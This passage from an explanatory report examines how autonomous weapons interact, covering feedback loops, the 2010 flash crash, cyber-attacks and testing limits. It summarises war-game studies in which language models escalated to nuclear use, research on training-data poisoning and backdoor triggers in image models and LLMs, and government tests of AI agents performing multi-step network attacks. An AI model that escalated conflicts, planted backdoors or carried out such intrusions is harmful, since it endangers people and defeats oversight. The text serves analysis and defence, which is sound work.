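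Opposing systems can also mislead each other without firing. Suppose two countries fly patrol drones that approach any unknown aircraft to within 2 km to identify it, and that treat any unknown aircraft coming within 3 km as hostile. Either drone would behave safely near an airliner that kept its course 10 km away. When the two drones meet, each approaches to identify the other and classifies it as hostile.

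Friendly systems are easier to test together than opposing ones, because their owners can share designs and hold joint trials. But different suppliers often build them, and each mainly tests its own product. The simplest problem is radio interference, such as Ukrainian jammers disrupting Ukrainian drones. In the worst case, a system attacks its own side, as American Patriot missile batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.

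Interference over targets is harder to notice. Suppose two missiles are approaching a town defended by two batteries from different suppliers. Each battery has time for one shot, hits 80% of the time and fires at the nearest missile, so both fire at the same one. On average they destroy 0.96 missiles, but they would destroy 1.6 if they divided the targets between them. Testing either battery alone would correctly show an 80% hit rate but would not reveal this loss.

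Friendly systems can also form a feedback loop. A drone might dive whenever a radar starts to track it, because diving helps it escape enemy missiles. An air-defense battery from another supplier might classify diving aircraft as probable attackers. If the battery's radar tracks the drone, the drone dives, and the battery becomes more likely to shoot it down.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by reacting to one another, often without a central controller. Its designers know every drone's rules, so they can test and simulate it much more thoroughly than an encounter between opposing systems. But the swarm's behaviour can depend on how many drones it has and how close together they fly, and both change as the enemy shoots drones down.

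### Why testing pairs is not enough

Ten types of system form 45 pairs, and 1,013 groups if larger combinations are included. Twenty types form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Testers would have to try each group in several kinds of terrain and weather, and with different numbers of each type.

This would matter less if success in every pair guaranteed success in larger groups, but it does not. Suppose each system answers the total activity of all the others, multiplied by $k$. If $N$ identical systems start at the same level, their activity at each step is multiplied by

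$$(N-1)\,k$$

With $k=0.6$, two systems are safe together because each response is only 60% as large as the action before it. With three systems, each responds to two others, so activity grows by 20% at every step. Testing the systems only in pairs would not reveal this failure.

The same thing can happen within one type. With $k=0.05$, activity in a swarm of 20 drones shrinks by 5% at each step, while in a swarm of 30 it grows by 45%, so a successful trial with 20 drones would be poor evidence of how 30 would behave. Eisen similarly thought that adding a third or fourth bookseller could lead to even stranger results.

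Engineers can avoid testing every group by keeping systems apart in separate areas, times or radio frequencies, as armies already do with guns and aircraft. They can also let each drone react to only a few neighbours. If a drone with $k=0.05$ reacts to at most ten others, the multiplier stays at or below 0.5 however large the swarm becomes. These precautions work well for friendly systems, but they don't control which systems the enemy uses.

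### The flash crash

In the best-documented case of automated systems disrupting one another, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes on 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis. Both focus on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

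At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold contracts only briefly, so they soon began selling too.

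Much of this trade was between the high-frequency traders themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the report's figures for the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, when these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program could not distinguish such trading from real demand. Every time two firms passed the same contract between them, volume rose, and so did the program's target.

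By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

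Experts still disagree about the cause. According to Fortune (2016), the regulators' report emphasised the fund's sale, a conclusion that drew wide criticism and that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling just ahead of slower traders when few orders were left. Their findings are not independent of the official account, because several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

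In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, the London trader in Scharre's example of behavioural hacking, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted doing this on the day of the crash. His orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market, and his program changed them more than 81,000 times.

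However, Sarao's program cancelled these orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the day's trading in *The Flash Crash*. According to a summary of their work, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and blamed the combination of market conditions and the way the large sale was carried out. Sarao could still have contributed by discouraging buyers earlier in the afternoon.

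These explanations differ over which trader's orders mattered most, but none requires a program to have malfunctioned. Investigators had records of every trade, including the account and the time to the second, yet they took almost five months to publish a first explanation and nearly five years to charge Sarao. After an unintended clash between weapons, each side would have only part of the evidence, and some of it would be in wreckage.

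### The circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States already had one for the whole market in 2010, but that year's crash was not broad enough to trigger it. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, from June 2010 exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved sharply within a five-minute window. But because the rule took effect only after an extreme trade, a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

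In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement that prevents the extreme trade itself. Nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, for example 5% above or below it. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also made the market-wide breaker more sensitive. From 2013, a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stopped all trading for 15 minutes, unless it came late in the day, and a fall of 20% closed the market until the next morning. The earlier thresholds were 10%, 20% and 30%.

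A trading pause works because every order has to pass through an exchange, so no trader can gain by ignoring the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more often, each followed by a reopening in which traders submit their orders together. The five-second stop in the E-mini is encouraging, but it is a single case, and buyers might have returned at those low prices anyway.

### From flash crash to flash war

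A flash war would be an armed conflict that automated systems start or enlarge before people can stop them. Battlefields resemble markets in that rivals hide their algorithms from one another, and the algorithms react to each other faster than people can. In both, many algorithms also respond to the same signals, so one disturbance can affect them all at once.

Physical limits are the most obvious difference between high-frequency trading and combat. Traders could pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times, but an army can fire each missile only once. Suppose two sides have 100 missiles each, and each answers an attack with 1.5 times as many missiles as it received. If a false alarm makes side A fire one missile, the exchange would stop when side A ran out during its sixth salvo, but by then the two sides would have fought a serious battle, firing about 168 missiles between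 them.

Delays between replies help more. Each reply takes time because missiles have to fly and crews or machines have to locate the launchers. If that takes ten minutes, side A's sixth salvo comes 100 minutes after its first, and a commander who stopped the exchange after half an hour would limit it to about eight missiles. With replies one second apart, side A would use up its stock in ten seconds. Drones already close to each other can react almost that fast, but an exchange between distant missile bases would be much slower.

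Weapons also differ in whether they produce a feedback loop. A system like Iron Dome, which only shoots down incoming rockets, destroys nothing the enemy has to defend, so its factor in the model is close to zero. The risk of a loop is greater with weapons that respond to fire by attacking launchers or radars.

Governments have no equivalent of a stock exchange that could pause both armies at once. But in the feedback model, a limit on one side alone can still help, as a maximum price would have done in the bookselling case. If side A never fires more than three missiles in reply, side B, answering with 1.5 times as many, never fires more than 4.5 on average. The firing then continues at a steady level until somebody stops it. But A fires less than its enemy throughout, so a government might hesitate to accept such a limit, or might remove it in a crisis.

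People also make most of the decisions that turn a skirmish into a war, such as whether to mobilise or invade, so a full-scale war within minutes is unlikely with present weapons. A local clash that ends before any commander understands it is more plausible, and it could still lead to war if leaders mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. Human judgement is a safeguard only if leaders have the time and information to use it. Unlike deaths in a clash, market losses can also be reversed, and most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. that day.

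### War games with language models

Researchers can't start a real crisis to see how automated systems behave, so some have put language models in charge of imaginary governments. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that are the usual starting point. According to that summary, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a game about the United States and China.

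In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models simultaneously announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

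| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic nuclear threats or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one case equals about seven percentage points. The last column therefore represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one. The other two were GPT-5.2's, and both resulted from simulated accidents, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

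Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give in, roughly as the feedback model predicts when the product of the factors is above 1. The language models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference.

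The study by Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is much larger, but its models do not interact. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to raise the pressure. They put each question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

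In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, mostly threatening, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences about danger and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models.

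A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the options each time. Even so, a single run is a poor basis for judging a model.

These experiments are weak evidence about deployed weapons. The models read a description of a crisis and choose a national policy, while a loitering munition processes sensor data to decide whether something is a target, usually with very different software. Nobody dies in the simulations, and the models may be imitating stories or strategy books in which crises escalate. They also act without the advisers, officers and allies who could object to a real government's decisions. Jensen and colleagues write that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses or should use such models.

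The studies are more relevant to the advice commanders receive than to autonomous weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models could still shape the options those people see. For autonomous weapons, the studies suggest only that a system that seems restrained in one set of scenarios may act very differently in another, so its factor in an exchange may not be a constant that anyone can measure beforehand.

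### How emergent behaviour can help a swarm

Designers often want emergent behaviour. Drones that keep a minimum distance from their neighbours, match their speed and stay near the group will fly as a flock, although no rule specifies flocking. If each drone also moves towards the nearest area that no other drone is searching, the remaining drones will spread out to fill the gap after some crash, without anyone having to notice the loss or send new orders.

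A swarm whose drones coordinate among themselves can be much harder to defeat than a group under central control, because it has no single weak point to attack. If 100 drones depend on one controller and the enemy has a 30% chance of destroying it, the enemy has a 30% chance of stopping all of them. If the drones instead coordinate among themselves and the enemy has a separate 30% chance of destroying each one, it will still destroy 30 on average, but the chance that fewer than half survive is well below one in 10,000.

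Flying close together also helps drones in a swarm resist jamming. If two drones are 50 metres apart and a jammer of equal power is a kilometre away, their signals to each other arrive about 400 times as strong as the jammer's. A swarm could therefore continue to coordinate after losing contact with its operator, which is useful in battle but not if the operator was trying to call it off.

The reactions between drones that help a swarm respond quickly can also spread mistakes. Suppose each drone has eight neighbours and passes on any report of a target that it accepts. If each neighbour accepts an unconfirmed report 10% of the time, a drone's report is accepted by 0.8 others on average, and about five drones accept a false report before it stops spreading. At 15%, the average rises to 1.2, and one false report can spread through most of the swarm. Real reports spread the same way, so suppressing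 false ones also makes the swarm slower to gather around a real target.

Drones can avoid much of this conflict by using reports to decide where to search but not whether to attack. A drone would fly towards a reported target and fire only if its own sensors confirmed it. This prevents unconfirmed reports from causing attacks, but it does not help when the drones all make the same mistake for the same reason.

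That is also the main weakness in the case for swarms. The calculation with 100 drones holds only if the enemy has to defeat each one separately, which is a reasonable assumption for gunfire. It breaks down in a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail at the same time. If every drone runs the same recogniser and a new kind of camouflage has a 30% chance of defeating it, the whole swarm has the same 30% chance of failing at once. Using different sensors or software in different drones would reduce this risk, but it would also give engineers more combinations to test.

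## Cyber-attacks on autonomous weapons

A cyber-attack changes or misuses a weapon's software or data. Jamming has to happen during a mission, but an intruder may tamper with a weapon years earlier, in a factory or a depot, and the damage can then affect every later mission. An intruder who altered a swarm's shared recogniser before launch could defeat every drone at once, as a new kind of camouflage might.

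### Entry points over a weapon's life

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a warning from the Pentagon's test office that any exchange of information could give an enemy access. An autonomous weapon exchanges information from the start of its development until its last mission. The table shows what an intruder could change at each stage.

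| Stage | What an intruder could alter | Possible effect in use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased components | Chips, operating systems, open-source code, ready-made models | Every weapon containing the part has the same hidden flaw |
| Training data | Images or their labels | The recogniser misses some targets or misreads objects with a certain mark |
| Trained model | The numbers the model has learned | The same, but with no trace in the training data |
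| Software updates | New code or a new model | A weapon becomes faulty after passing its tests |
| Mission data | Maps, target descriptions, protected areas, time limits | The weapon works as designed but attacks the wrong thing |
| Command networks | Orders, intelligence, status reports | Users launch at a false target, or think a faulty weapon is healthy |
| Maintenance equipment | Sensor settings, stored software, inspection results | A fault enters the weapon and passes inspection |

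Weapon builders buy much of their hardware and software from outside suppliers. In UNIDIR's 2017 paper on software attack, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard warned that armed forces often adopt civilian technology and try to add military-level security afterwards. A flaw in a bought component may be a mistake or a deliberate back door, and the builders may not be able to tell which. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years.

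Software updates repair flaws, but they also give an intruder a trusted route into weapons that have already passed their tests. Engineers can make a weapon reject any update without a valid digital signature, a code that shows who issued the update. This blocks forged updates, but not software that an intruder altered before the supplier signed it. GAO notes that attackers can also learn about a flaw from the announcement of its repair, then look for it in systems that haven't been updated yet.

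Mission data matter more for an autonomous weapon than for a piloted one. A pilot whose map marks a hospital as a barracks might notice the ambulances outside, but an autonomous weapon applies whatever data its users loaded before launch. Anyone who can edit its list of targets or protected areas can therefore redirect it without changing its software.

Keeping a weapon off the internet closes only some of these routes. Memory sticks and discs can carry malicious software into isolated systems, and radio and radar receivers take in information from outside. An intruder may also enter through an unimportant component and reach more important ones from there. GAO cites researchers who in 2015 reached a Jeep's internal network through an internet-connected component and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes remotely.

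### Four outcomes

An intruder can stop a weapon, degrade its performance, feed it false information or take control of it. Users will notice if the weapon stops, but they may not suspect an attack. GAO describes one test in which testers rebooted a system to simulate an attack, but its operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. Users will also notice that someone else has taken control of a weapon once it flies off or attacks its own side, but it may already have done harm by then.

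A slight drop in a weapon's performance is much harder to notice. Suppose a weapon normally hits its target in 75% of attacks, and an intruder lowers this to 60%. Over 20 attacks, the average number of hits falls from 15 to 12. But a weapon that nobody had tampered with would still have about a 10% chance of hitting 12 times or fewer. Users would need roughly 60 attacks to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would also need to know that 75% was the normal rate for those conditions, since snow or a new decoy could cause the same drop.

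A weapon that acts on false information can still pass every check of its own systems. If an intruder adds a friendly radar to the list of enemy radars, the weapon will find that radar, match it to the list and attack it with high confidence. Its records will show a successful mission. To discover the change, users must compare the list with a copy that the intruder couldn't reach, or find out what the weapon hit. False navigation signals can produce the same outcome without any intrusion.

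Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, combined both methods. As Vignard recounts, it destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site by making them spin out of control. It also showed the operators normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect the software.

Some attackers may prefer to be noticed. Vignard expects that if an enemy turned an autonomous weapon against civilians or the forces using it, commanders might ground the whole class of weapons while they investigated. The enemy could then disable a fleet by hacking one weapon.

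### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. A crude attack might mislabel many pictures of tanks, and developers would probably catch it because the model would do badly on clean test images. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

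Training fits a model to the altered examples in the same way as to the genuine ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples contain the trigger, training adjusts the model's numbers, $\theta$, to minimise

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^{\tau}),\,y')\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $x$ is an ordinary image with its correct label $y$, $x^{\tau}$ is an image with the trigger added, and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants. The two terms barely conflict because ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so a large network can learn the wrong answer for triggered images and stay accurate on the rest.

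A poisoner has an advantage over someone who makes adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses the model already has. The poisoner creates the weakness and can choose a trigger that is easy to reproduce outdoors. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign recogniser that labelled over 90% of stop signs as speed limits when they carried a small sticker. The effect partly survived when they retrained the network on signs from another country. A weapon builder who adapts a ready-made model may therefore inherit a planted weakness.

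More recently, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training data an attacker has to alter. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and added documents in which a short trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. A hundred documents did not reliably have this effect. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

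In this experiment, the number of altered documents mattered more than their share of the dataset, so a larger dataset offered less protection than developers might have expected. The result may not carry over to weapons, because the models processed text, the effect was simple, and an attacker would still have to get altered examples past the people who select a military dataset. However, if an army retrains its recogniser on battlefield footage, the enemy may be able to influence the training data through what it chooses to show, without breaking into any computer system.

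Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a trigger. If the trigger pattern occurs by chance in one image in a million, a test with 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing it. Engineers can search a model for small patterns that change many of its answers, but they may miss a kind of trigger they did not think to look for. A record of every training image's source would help them trace the problem once they suspected it.

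### What autonomy changes

Autonomy reduces the attention people give to each weapon. A person steering one drone can watch it constantly, but a person supervising 20 has about three minutes an hour for each. If a weapon has no communications link, nobody can monitor it until the mission ends. Vignard argues that a flaw shared by a whole class of weapons may therefore go unnoticed for longer. She cites an estimate that even in ordinary software, such flaws last ten months on average before somebody finds and repairs them.

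Operators may also become less able to tell when a weapon has been hacked. Learning systems are valued partly because they sometimes solve problems in ways no person would. Vignard gives the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts called "non-human". Operators used to surprising but successful manoeuvres have less reason to suspect an intruder when a weapon does something strange.

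A weapon that needs no constant communications link gives attackers fewer ways to break in. A remotely piloted drone has to accept commands throughout its flight, so an intruder who can imitate its operator may be able to steer it. A weapon that accepts no commands after launch can't be hijacked this way, but its users can't recall it or repair a flaw they discover during a long patrol.

Vignard asks whether users could at least order such a weapon to shut down safely. The receiver for that order would be an entry point for attackers. Designers could reduce the danger by making the receiver accept only an authenticated order to stop attacking, and by keeping it separate from the rest of the software. If this separation held, an intruder who forged the order could disable the weapon but not redirect it.

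Cutting the link also does not protect a weapon from tampering before launch. A munition that flies for nine hours might have spent ten years in storage, during which maintenance crews may have connected equipment to it many times. For a weapon without a link, the security of suppliers and depots probably matters more than security in flight.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out that physical weapons depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so the damage from a single compromised weapon would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. The damage could be much greater if many weapons share the same flaw.

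### Uniform or diverse software

An intruder who spends a year finding one flaw can use it against every weapon that runs the same software. Armies could reduce this risk by running different software in different units. Vignard weighs this benefit against the extra testing that mixed software requires and the unforeseen interactions it causes, as with the diving drone and the air-defence battery.

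Diversity can also delay repairs. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Suppose a team tests one patch at a time, taking three months for each, and every version of the software needs two patches a year. The team can keep up with one version, but with four it would have eight patches to test each year and time for only four, so its backlog would keep growing. Some deployed weapons can receive patches only when they return to particular places, which adds to the delay. An army with many versions would have fewer weapons exposed to any one flaw, but might have more weapons in use with flaws that attackers already know about.

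Software from different suppliers may be less diverse than it looks, because the suppliers may use the same operating system, open-source code or public training images. A trigger hidden in those images could affect image-recognition software from more than one supplier.

Armies can standardise the messages that weapons exchange while letting suppliers write different code to handle them, although a mistake in the standard would still affect every weapon that uses it. They could also use different suppliers only for the most important checks, for instance by having a second supplier write the program that enforces protected areas and time limits. This would avoid much of the extra testing while making it harder for a single flaw to defeat both the target recogniser and the limits on its use.

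### Official reviews of American weapons

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and concerns weapons in general. GAO's 2018 review of weapons still in development found that nearly all the major programmes operationally tested from 2012 to 2017 had flaws an enemy could have used to compromise their missions. In one case, two testers gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time.

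Operators often failed to notice intrusions by test teams. One team went undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. In a further test, the warning system correctly detected the intruders, but it gave warnings so often that operators had stopped paying attention to them. Known flaws also remained. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

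Programme officials told GAO that some tests were unrealistic because testers received more information than an enemy would have. Testers replied that an enemy could spend months or years on a weapon, whereas most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests may therefore exaggerate how quickly an enemy could break in, while missing many flaws that a patient enemy would find. The tests also used mostly basic or moderately advanced methods and did not cover counterfeit parts. GAO adds that its examples come from individual weapons, whose builders may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service.

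GAO's 2021 follow-up, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, found that programmes were testing more during development. But the contracts for three of the five programmes it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps issue guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of the 2028 financial year, more than seven years after the recommendation.

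The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported that relatively simple cyber-attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions in the 2023 financial year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could. Four could not and two could only partly, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber-attack.

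Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The rise to 50% is encouraging, but if the underlying rate were still 30%, at least six of 12 systems would pass about 12% of the time by chance. The office also assesses different systems each year, and survivability includes threats other than cyber-attack. Some test teams were not allowed to attack certain networks or subsystems.

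The office may also find this work harder to do. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee weapons. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports a warning from the same GAO report that the drive to field new weapons quickly may outpace independent testing.

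Very little of this evidence is specifically about autonomous weapons. For security reasons, GAO did not name the weapons it reviewed, and DOT&E's summary figures do not separate autonomous weapons from other systems. DOT&E's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* mainly discusses autonomy as something the office needs better ways to test. The office asks for simulated ranges for autonomous systems, staff able to measure the risks of AI-enabled ones, and more people who can act as cyber-attackers. Autonomous weapons probably have similar weaknesses to other weapons because they use many of the same suppliers, networks and kinds of software, but the official figures cannot show whether they have more or fewer.

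### Network attacks by AI systems

The attackers in these tests were people, but AI systems can now do much of the same work. Dubber and Lazar argued in June 2025 that AI tools could already support every stage of a cyber-attack, although the tools were weakest at deciding reliably how to complete the operation. They knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous military agent for such attacks. They also cautioned that the narrow contests in which AI had succeeded do not reflect how messy real networks are.

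*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven AI models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run completed 22 steps. The paper estimates that these would take a human expert about six hours, out of 14 for the whole attack.

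In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In the earlier study, models did worse on a simulated industrial control system, which is closer to the machinery inside a weapon. The newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps. Results on the company network improved quickly, so that figure may already be out of date.

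These results do not show that an AI system could break into a hardened weapon. The institute designed its ranges with a route to the goal, and left out active defenders and many common security tools. It also did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute said it could not tell from these tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Defences that make each step a little harder can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, an attacker with a 30% chance of completing them all would have a 96% chance of success at each. Lowering that to 85% would cut the chance of completing the attack to about 0.6%. But an attacker who could try 100 times unnoticed would still have a more than 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so detecting failed attempts is as important as making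 each step harder.

A weapon also differs from an office network in ways that should make it harder to attack. It may run special-purpose software on unusual hardware and spend most of its life disconnected from any network. Attackers might be unable to practise without capturing one. GAO's findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on these differences, since people with simple tools broke into real weapon systems that their builders thought were secure.

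The simulated company network is more like a weapon supplier's office network than a weapon. Suppliers may keep training data, trained models and future updates on such networks. AI-run attacks are therefore probably a more immediate danger to these networks than to a weapon in flight, and a successful attack could affect every unit the supplier delivers.

Defenders can use AI too. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which machines had to find and repair software flaws within seconds, after which the Pentagon hired the winning team to look for flaws in military software. But finding a flaw faster helps defenders only if they can also repair it faster. An attacker can use a new flaw immediately, while a weapon's owners may need months to test the patch and longer to install it on weapons already deployed.

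## What testing can show about failures in war

An army that repairs a flaw has to test the repaired weapon before relying on it, and how much the test proves depends partly on the number of trials. Suppose a weapon completes $n$ trials without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$ per trial, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

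$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is just under 1%. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

Testing for rare failures takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

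Some weapons also have very many chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Its 2005 summary noted that coalition aircraft flew up to 41,000 sorties in a war with 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without an error.

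### Three assumptions that war breaks

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions in use match those in the test, and that the weapon stays the same.

Trials on the same day, at the same range and against the same targets are not fully independent. Suppose testers run 300 clean trials, 30 on each of ten days, and the weapon has a flaw that appears only in certain weather. For that flaw, the test amounts to ten trials, because each day's 30 trials took place in the same weather. The test report would list 300 successes, but the upper bound on how often such weather occurs would be 26%.

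Matching conditions are even harder to arrange. If a share $s$ of the weapon's uses falls outside the tested conditions, the trials give no information about those uses, and the weapon could fail in all of them. The most that testers can then promise is a failure rate no higher than

$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n}+s$$

With $s$ at 10%, 300 clean trials give a limit of 10.9% and 10,000 clean trials give 10.03%. Testers can lower the limit much further only by testing in more kinds of conditions. An enemy can raise $s$ by choosing when and how to fight. KataGo's defeats showed that a long clean record is little protection against an opponent who looks for flaws if earlier opponents did not.

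The weapon is also likely to change after testing. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armies buy hardware over decades but have to change its software and AI models within days or hours. If testers treated every weekly update as a new weapon, they would need 15,600 failure-free trials a year to keep the bound at 1%. Most updates change little, so engineers can reasonably carry over some earlier evidence. But they need a reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour, and this is hard to establish for a retrained neural network.

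### When all the weapons fail together

A failure rate also doesn't show how failures cluster. Each fleet in the table has 1,000 weapons and loses about ten per operation on average. In the first, each weapon has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the second, all the weapons share a flaw that conditions trigger in 1% of operations. In the third, each weapon has a 0.9% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw stops every weapon.

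| Fleet | Average failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Mostly independent, with a rare shared flaw | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The first fleet would lose more than 25 weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 operations, so a commander could allow for failures by sending a few spares. Spares of the same type would not help the second fleet. Over 100 operations in varying conditions, it would have a 63% chance of failing completely at least once. Even the third fleet would have about a 10% chance.

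Scharre therefore considers both the probability of a failure and its consequences, which depend on how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it. Ten wrong attacks spread over a campaign would be terrible, but 1,000 in one afternoon could destroy a friendly unit or start a war. An enemy who discovers the trigger can also choose when to use it, so the 1% figure no longer applies.

Testing many copies of a weapon in the same conditions is a poor way to find a shared flaw, because the copies will all pass or all fail. Testers would learn more by testing one copy in many different conditions. They would still need many copies to find faults in individual weapons, such as a badly soldered joint.

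Using different software in different weapons reduces the danger of their failing together by less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams at two universities independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

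### Normal accidents

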